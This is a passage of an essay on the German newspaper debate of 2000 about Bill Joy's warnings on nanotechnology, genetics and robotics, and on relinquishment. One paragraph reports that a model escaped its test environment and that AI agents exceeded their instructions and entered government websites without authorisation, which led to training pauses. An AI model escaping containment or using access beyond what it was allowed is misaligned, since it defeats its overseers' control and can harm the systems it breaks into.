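Freitas has a good answer to Drexler's image of a biosphere turned to dust within days, but a much weaker one to Joy's fear of a weapon that attacks only certain people. Six billion human bodies of 60 kilograms each weigh 3.6 × 10^11 kilograms. Converting all of them into replicators would release about as much heat as the sun delivers to Earth in three and a half minutes, too little for a thermometer in orbit to give warning. Even if the replicators were detected, someone would still have to destroy them, and Freitas relied on equally advanced nanotechnology to do it. Joy objected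 to a nanotechnological shield of this kind in late 2000, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and Merkle. The heat calculation does not apply to engineered diseases or intelligent robots.

### Schirrmacher goes to Dallas

Schirrmacher visited Freitas at Zyvex and wrote about him in the FAZ of 1 August. He opens by pretending to be relieved that Joy's worries are only science fiction, "the irrational fears of a run away engineer", and that Freitas has written a paper refuting them. He then finds that Freitas takes the worries seriously. The paper's 30 pages of calculations mostly explain how to recognise that nanorobots are multiplying and what to do about it, and do not settle whether nanorobots are possible.

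Schirrmacher had understood the paper's purpose, and he saw how odd it was that Joy and Freitas were arguing in detail about a technology for which, he wrote, "even the word infancy would be premature". Zyvex was still working on tweezers half a millimetre long, and Freitas admitted that the company could move single atoms but not place them exactly where it wanted. But Schirrmacher left the possibilities and hazards of nanotechnology to "better informed colleagues" and turned to the scientists' imagination.

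Freitas had told Schirrmacher he was a devoted fan of Star Trek. Joy had watched the series as a boy, and the head of research at Microsoft kept souvenirs of it in his office. Schirrmacher compared them to Heinrich Schliemann, the German archaeologist who grew up obsessed with Homer and went looking for Troy. He thought the new engineers were looking for the utopias of their childhood and now had the money to build them. He thought fear of death also motivated them. Zyvex's backer, Jim van Ehr, had just turned 50 and was growing impatient, and nearly everyone in its laboratory liked the idea of being frozen after death.

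Schirrmacher complained that German intellectuals had reserved most of their contempt for the passage where Joy describes what influenced him. He said they had worried for decades about what Hollywood would do to children, but only laughed now that those children were running laboratories. The complaint is fair and suits an arts section, but knowing where Joy and Freitas got their ideas doesn't help anyone decide whether a replicator would overheat. Schirrmacher wrote about the literary side of the dispute and left such technical questions to others.

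His main example was HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. Several scientists had concluded in a book from MIT Press that real computers would not even be able to talk as HAL does. Schirrmacher thought it more important that HAL had inspired researchers to try. He was right about that, and computers now talk fluently.

### Could anyone give the research up?

Kurzweil had two objections to relinquishment. The first was practical, that no moratorium had ever stopped the growth of knowledge. Brödner, who otherwise had little patience with Kurzweil, agreed with him on this. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil adds that stopping would be wrong even if it were possible, because it is human nature to develop technology ever faster. He says that people who want to stay as they are suffer from "a misplaced fond remembrance of what human beings used to be". Someone who expects the next stage to kill people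 has no reason to accept this second objection. The practical objection is more serious, because although Joy could point to the American decision to give up biological weapons, biologists went on studying the germs.

Freitas and Merkle went further and argued that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. In their view, a ban on molecular nanotechnology would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that would otherwise be developing defences. The second claim is more important, and it assumes that those groups can build a defence that works. If attack is much easier than defence, delaying everyone may still be better.

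In 2026 two leading AI companies did stop some of their work for a while. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused it again in September, after AI agents went beyond their instructions and got into government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." That pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live Internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

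Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. The purpose was to improve security and alignment (making sure the model does what its makers intend). In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues, as Merkle did in 2000, that others would go ahead, and adds that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely.

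These pauses have little in common with the relinquishment Joy wanted, which was meant to bind everyone and had no end date. OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped particular training runs for a matter of weeks so they could carry on more safely. The pauses show that a company can hold back valuable work while its rivals are close behind, but none lasted long enough to test whether a permanent halt could hold. Amodei's proposals for legislation are closer to what Joy wanted. He wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, somewhat like Joy's inspectors, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

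Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is not enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland wants a real pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He expects making the risk very small to take many years, far longer than America's lead. He would still resume development, as slowly as possible, if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

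The FAZ apparently recruited Eliezer Yudkowsky for its series. He was a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which wanted to build an AI more intelligent than people. In *Article to appear in FAZ tomorrow*, Yudkowsky (2000) told a mailing list on 30 August 2000 that the newspaper would print his "Transhuman AI and the Singularity" the next day. There is no confirmation that the article appeared, and its argument is unknown. Yudkowsky later moved a long way towards Joy's position. By 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares were calling for a worldwide ban on building AI more intelligent than people.

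## German criticism, the book of 2001 and what followed

Schirrmacher's collection, *Die Darwin AG*, came out in Cologne in 2001 as a paperback from Kiepenheuer & Witsch, which had also published the German edition of Kurzweil's book. The subtitle translates as "how nanotechnology, biotechnology and computers dream the new human being". Halfmann's title, "Schlecht geträumt?" ("Badly dreamed?"), is probably a joke about that subtitle.

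Halfmann treats the book as a record of what engineers and computer scientists had predicted in the FAZ's arts pages. He quotes Kurzweil, Joy and Brooks, but only Joy's text has a firm date of publication in the newspaper. In the book's introduction, Schirrmacher is amazed at how far back the new technological elite goes for its ideas. Halfmann is surprised by this reaction, since anyone who calls a future good or bad has to take the standard from the past.

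It is uncertain which German authors, if any, Schirrmacher included alongside the Americans. It is also hard to name German opponents who wrote in the newspaper. The geneticist Lehrach wrote there about the genome, but he ranked it above the moon landing, so he was hardly an opponent. The critics whose arguments are known published them elsewhere.

### Playing avant-garde

Hermes published his attack in the left-wing weekly Jungle World in August 2000. He thought the FAZ's arts pages had always wanted a culture war. In the 1980s they had played down the uniqueness of the Holocaust, and later they had defended the Western canon against political correctness. Hermes wrote that the paper's department of "dangerous thinking" had since run short of material and had now found some in high technology. He heard the same tone as in the quarrel over political correctness, a whining admiration for an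 America that had long had what Germany still lacked.

He argued that the FAZ could look new only by leaving out everything Germans had already said on the subject in the 1990s, especially in the arts. He cited the 1993 exhibition "Posthuman" in Hamburg and a festival on genetic art and artificial life that Peter Weibel had directed at Ars Electronica. He also noted the absence of the American theorist Donna Haraway, who had taken up high-tech scenarios for feminism.

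The charge is partly fair. Schirrmacher had written as if Europe were not paying attention, and these events show that some people there were. But Ars Electronica takes place in Austria, and Hermes himself says that such projects were as dubiously fascinated by technology as the FAZ was. He mentions more critical work on biotechnology but doesn't name any. He therefore shows that the newspaper was late, but not that it had missed a better answer to Joy.

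Hermes also asked what would be left for an arts section to do. If people are about to become marginal and machines will set and solve all the problems, there is little reason to write about novels or films. He quoted Kurzweil's forecast that by 2019 humans and machines would create most works of art together, and that by 2029 many of the leading artists would be machines. These were bold visions, he wrote, but what were they doing in a feuilleton? Of Kurzweil's forecasts, though, the ones about art seem the most obviously suited to arts pages.

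Hermes's article is unreliable on details. He called Kurzweil an employee of Sun, Joy's company, and complained that the FAZ kept repeating two names, Kurzweil and Joy, although it also covered Venter heavily. He wrote about the paper's motives and never considered whether Joy might be right. He suspected that competition from the Internet had pushed an elegant newspaper into playing the rebel, and he hoped the debate would peter out from boredom or a lack of writers.

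Stalder (2000) made a similar complaint when he posted *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)* to nettime, a mailing list for criticism of the Internet, on 19 September. In two sentences above the review, he wrote that it was sad that this of all books had woken the German feuilleton to technology's cultural implications, and that "the slumber must have been very deep indeed."

Stalder found Kurzweil's technical forecast sophisticated and well grounded, but his account of society obtuse. Kurzweil presents intelligent machines as the necessary next step of evolution, which makes computer scientists both its raw material and its heroes. Stalder suspected a wish to take credit for the machines without accepting responsibility for them. This objection doesn't depend on whether the machines arrive, so twenty-six years of progress in computing have not weakened it.

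The rest of the press was less hostile. The article of 31 July on the victory of the third culture appeared in the weekly Die Woche, according to Edge's collection of press notices (2000). *The Victory of the Third Culture* (Edge, 2000) said that the old intellectuals had little advice to give on cloning or embryo selection and would have to let scientists supply "the building blocks of a new world image". Die Woche saw a danger in this and quoted the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's 1958 remark that the scientist was slipping into the role of a priest. It added that scientists, unlike priests, have to back up their proclamations with experiments. The Berliner Zeitung's magazine ran a profile of Brockman on 8 September with several of the same passages, so one writer may well have written both articles.

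Alan Posener was sharper in the daily Die Welt on 20 November. In an article that appears in English in Edge's *How the slogan "The Third Culture" has become a runaway success* (2000), he argued that scientists cut off from the humanities mistake their models for reality and forget how much they owe to the spirit of their time. He thought the arts pages should supply the history and philosophy. He also reported that Schirrmacher's manifesto had met with criticism "in his own house", and that Schirrmacher had then changed his reason for covering science from curiosity to danger. If so, the change took no more than two weeks, because by then Schirrmacher was introducing Joy's warning on the front page.

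Posener quoted Brockman as saying that Schirrmacher's third culture was not his own. Brockman protested in a letter to the editor that the remark was out of context, but he didn't deny making it. He also praised Schirrmacher for starting a serious debate among German thinkers.

### Fast hardware and meaning

Brödner, who worked at a research institute for work and technology in Gelsenkirchen, challenged the technical forecasts themselves. He thought computers did well on clearly structured problems for which people can spell out the necessary knowledge, as in chess or mathematical proof procedures, but did badly at common sense, acting in context and understanding ordinary language. Neural networks were good at recognising patterns but, Brödner wrote, failed at the logical processing of compound symbolic expressions. Kurzweil wanted to combine neural networks with decision-tree searches and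 evolving programs, but Brödner objected that Kurzweil never explained how such different methods would fit together.

He thought faster chips would not help, because nobody knew how the brain gives its patterns of excitation a meaning that suits the situation. He called this the question of how to get "from physics to semantics", and thought Kurzweil had not even noticed it. A computer can turn speech into text without understanding the sentences.

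Brödner therefore considered Joy's essay a wildly exaggerated panic over visions that had no prospect of coming true for a long time. In his view, Joy had adopted the idea of nanorobots without reservation and added nothing of substance. The German book by Drexler and his co-authors was more sober than Kurzweil's or Moravec's, but it left largely unexplained how molecular computers would work, be made and copy themselves.

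Brödner was right about the nanorobots. His argument about meaning is weaker as a reply to Joy, who was afraid of machines that do people's work better than people can. A company that replaces its staff with software wants the work done and need not care whether the software understands anything. To answer Joy, Brödner needed to show that machines cannot do the work without understanding it. He seems to have believed this, but his evidence was that programs in 2001 still did such work poorly.

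He was angriest with the newspaper. He welcomed the arts pages' new interest in technology but objected that they had given a huge amount of space to prophets of salvation and doom without adequately countering them. He considered the genome pages typical. The letters depict the structure of a molecule, but the FAZ had presented them as a text, the "book of life", when nobody knew in detail what they meant. He thought that Schirrmacher, as a philologist, should have known the difference between a picture and a text. He wanted several disciplines to debate what machines can do and what society should want from them, and he recommended the last part of a series in the news magazine Der Spiegel, on research into consciousness, as a model.

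Judging from the known texts, the complaint is justified. Schirrmacher reported Freitas's reply to Joy, but Freitas and Joy disagreed about how dangerous self-replicating nanorobots would be, and both thought someone might build them. Lanier disputed the forecasts for computers, but it is not clear that the FAZ printed his essay.

### Nearly thirty years late

Brödner cited a 1958 paper by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, to show how little such prophecies are worth. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Brödner remarked that it was too bad none of this had come true, and none of it had by the 1968 deadline.

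By the time Brödner wrote, however, computers had managed the first and arguably the second. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. In 1996, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the algebra of logic that mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s. The theorem's importance is debatable, but Simon and Newell seem to have been wrong mainly about the date.

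Brödner could reply that he had counted chess and proof procedures among the things computers do well, and that both programs followed explicit rules. Neural networks are a harder case for him. He thought they would fail at compound symbolic expressions "because of their behaviourist nature", and a proof in algebra consists almost entirely of such expressions. Yet in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both built on neural networks, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which he had listed among the weak points of the older methods. Such models have since worked on research problems.

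The proofs don't settle his question about meaning, because a proof is correct if each line follows from earlier ones, whether or not the model that wrote it understands the symbols. The proofs also don't show whether the model is conscious, which is a separate question. Brödner never said what a machine would have to do to show that it understood a sentence. If using words correctly in new situations is enough, today's models have gone a long way towards meeting the demand, but if understanding also requires inner experience, no theorem could meet it.

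### Robots without a role

Halfmann was more interested in the place robots would have in society than in what they could do. In the sociology he follows, society consists of communications, not people. A company, for example, carries on while its employees sleep and after they retire or die. Nobody coordinates the intentions of everyone on Earth, and markets only reward or disappoint people after they have made their decisions. Individuals take part in society through particular roles, such as patient, pupil or skilled worker, and never as whole human beings.

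Halfmann therefore argued that technology cannot push people out of the centre of society, because they do not occupy it. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed them from some central place, and brain research and sociology had continued the process. To compete with people, a robot would have to qualify for roles. Companies, courts and families would decide whether it could sign a contract, bear legal responsibility or be loved. Any new technology must also find buyers and satisfy laws and moral standards, which few inventions do. Halfmann expected even the most advanced nanorobots to end up with "small but possibly fine supporting roles".

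None of this would stop a disease. A virus can spread without legal recognition, and someone who releases one as a weapon doesn't need buyers. Companies outlive their employees because other people take over the jobs, and nobody could do that if everyone died. Halfmann deals with the physical threat in a parenthesis. He says robots and people would not compete for the same supplies, since "the ones consume electricity, the others beef steaks". He then admits that some pessimists murmur about nanorobots that eat living things, including people, but says no more about them. Joy and Freitas were writing about exactly those nanorobots. Even robots that run on electricity might compete with people for the land where cattle graze, as Moravec's robot industries would.

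Halfmann's theory is more useful for understanding the slow slide into dependence that troubled Joy, in which nobody intends to hand over power. If society runs without anyone's overall intention, as Halfmann says, that slide becomes more plausible, and Joy's remedy looks harder to carry out, because relinquishment needs nearly everyone to agree on a purpose and stick to it.

Halfmann wrote that, outside films, no technology had yet moved that far into a social role. There has since been at least a dispute about one, the chatbot ChatGPT. Soon after it appeared in November 2022, a few scientific papers listed it as an author. In January 2023 the journals Nature and Science ruled this out, Nature on the ground that an author has to answer for the work and a program cannot. This fits Halfmann's view that institutions decide who may fill a role, whatever the machine can do, though a researcher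 could still lose a job to one.

His account of Joy's forecast needs correcting. Halfmann has Joy start from a doubling of computer speed every two years and conclude that computers will match the human brain around 2020. Joy's date was 2030, and 2020 was Kurzweil's date for the hardware. The two-year pace does not lead to either. In Stalder's summary of Kurzweil, the brain performs about 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and a desktop computer of 2000 about 10^9. The gap is a factor of 20 million:

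2 × 10^16 ÷ 10^9 = 2 × 10^7, or a little over 24 doublings.

If computing power doubled every two years, a desktop computer would take 48 years, until about 2048, to reach Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Reaching it by 2020 would take a doubling every ten months. The millionfold gain Joy predicted by 2030 would still leave a desktop computer at a twentieth of that figure, although he expected human-level computing power in about thirty years.

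### Technology assessment and later verdicts

Halfmann called the prophecies in the book a form of technology assessment aimed at media attention. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely consequences before it is in wide use. Professional assessors soon took up the same visions. In 2003 the German parliament's technology assessment office completed a report on nanotechnology that discussed Drexler's assemblers and the fears about them as well as new materials and electronics. The office's director, the philosopher Armin Grunwald, argued that experts should assess such visions in their own right, because they influence funding and public opinion long before anyone knows whether the technology will work. This is close to the scrutiny Brödner had found lacking in the FAZ. It is hard to say how much the newspaper contributed to this change, since Joy's essay was famous anyway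 and the American government was by then spending heavily on nanotechnology.

In a 2003 conference volume, the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg, a state academy, addressed Joy's question about forbidden knowledge more directly. It considered it almost self-evident that scientific freedom needs limits. It wanted informed citizens to bring in their own values and fears and help politicians and ethics commissions set those limits, because mistakes would be almost impossible to reverse. Joy had relied mainly on inspectors and the conscience of scientists, and had said much less about who would decide.

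Schirrmacher later moved away from nanorobots. In 2000 he had made fun of intellectuals who could not cope with a word processor, but he opened *Payback* (2009), a book about information overload, by confessing that he could no longer keep up. In *Ego* (2013) he argued that economists and the military had built a model of the selfish, calculating human being into computers, which now imposed it on everyone else. Grey goo plays no part in these books, but their worry that people adapt to machines that decide for them was already in Joy's essay.

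Schirrmacher died in 2014. In *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, published in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Kreye (2018) wrote that Schirrmacher had a gift for starting the right debates, but ahead of their time, and that he saw both utopias and dystopias in the digital future. The occasion for the article was *Reclaim Autonomy*, a volume from a symposium in Schirrmacher's honour, with contributors including the economist Shoshana Zuboff and the critic Evgeny Morozov. Kreye found that Schirrmacher's legacy had visibly shrunk in the FAZ's feuilleton. Kreye was not impartial about this tradition, because he had been a guest at Brockman's country house in 2007 and recommended Edge to his readers as the place to find the debates of the future.

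The third culture's reputation has held up less well than Schirrmacher's. When Brockman turned 70 in 2011, the German press review Perlentaucher mentioned his famous phrase and asked who still remembered it. In 2019, as Perlentaucher's *John Brockman* records, Morozov pointed out that Edge had taken money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein when rumours of his abuse of under-age girls were already going round. Morozov, himself a Brockman client, called the third culture a perfect shield for business interests behind an intellectual pose. Epstein's funding is relevant to how far a newspaper should have relied on one agent's list of important thinkers, though not to whether Joy or Kurzweil was right. German critics were already uneasy about that reliance in 2000.

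The FAZ has since printed such criticism itself. In October 2025, the media scholar Martin Müller described in the paper how Edge, from which the FAZ had translated a number of articles, set up a "counter-canon", promising to settle questions in the humanities with concepts from natural science.
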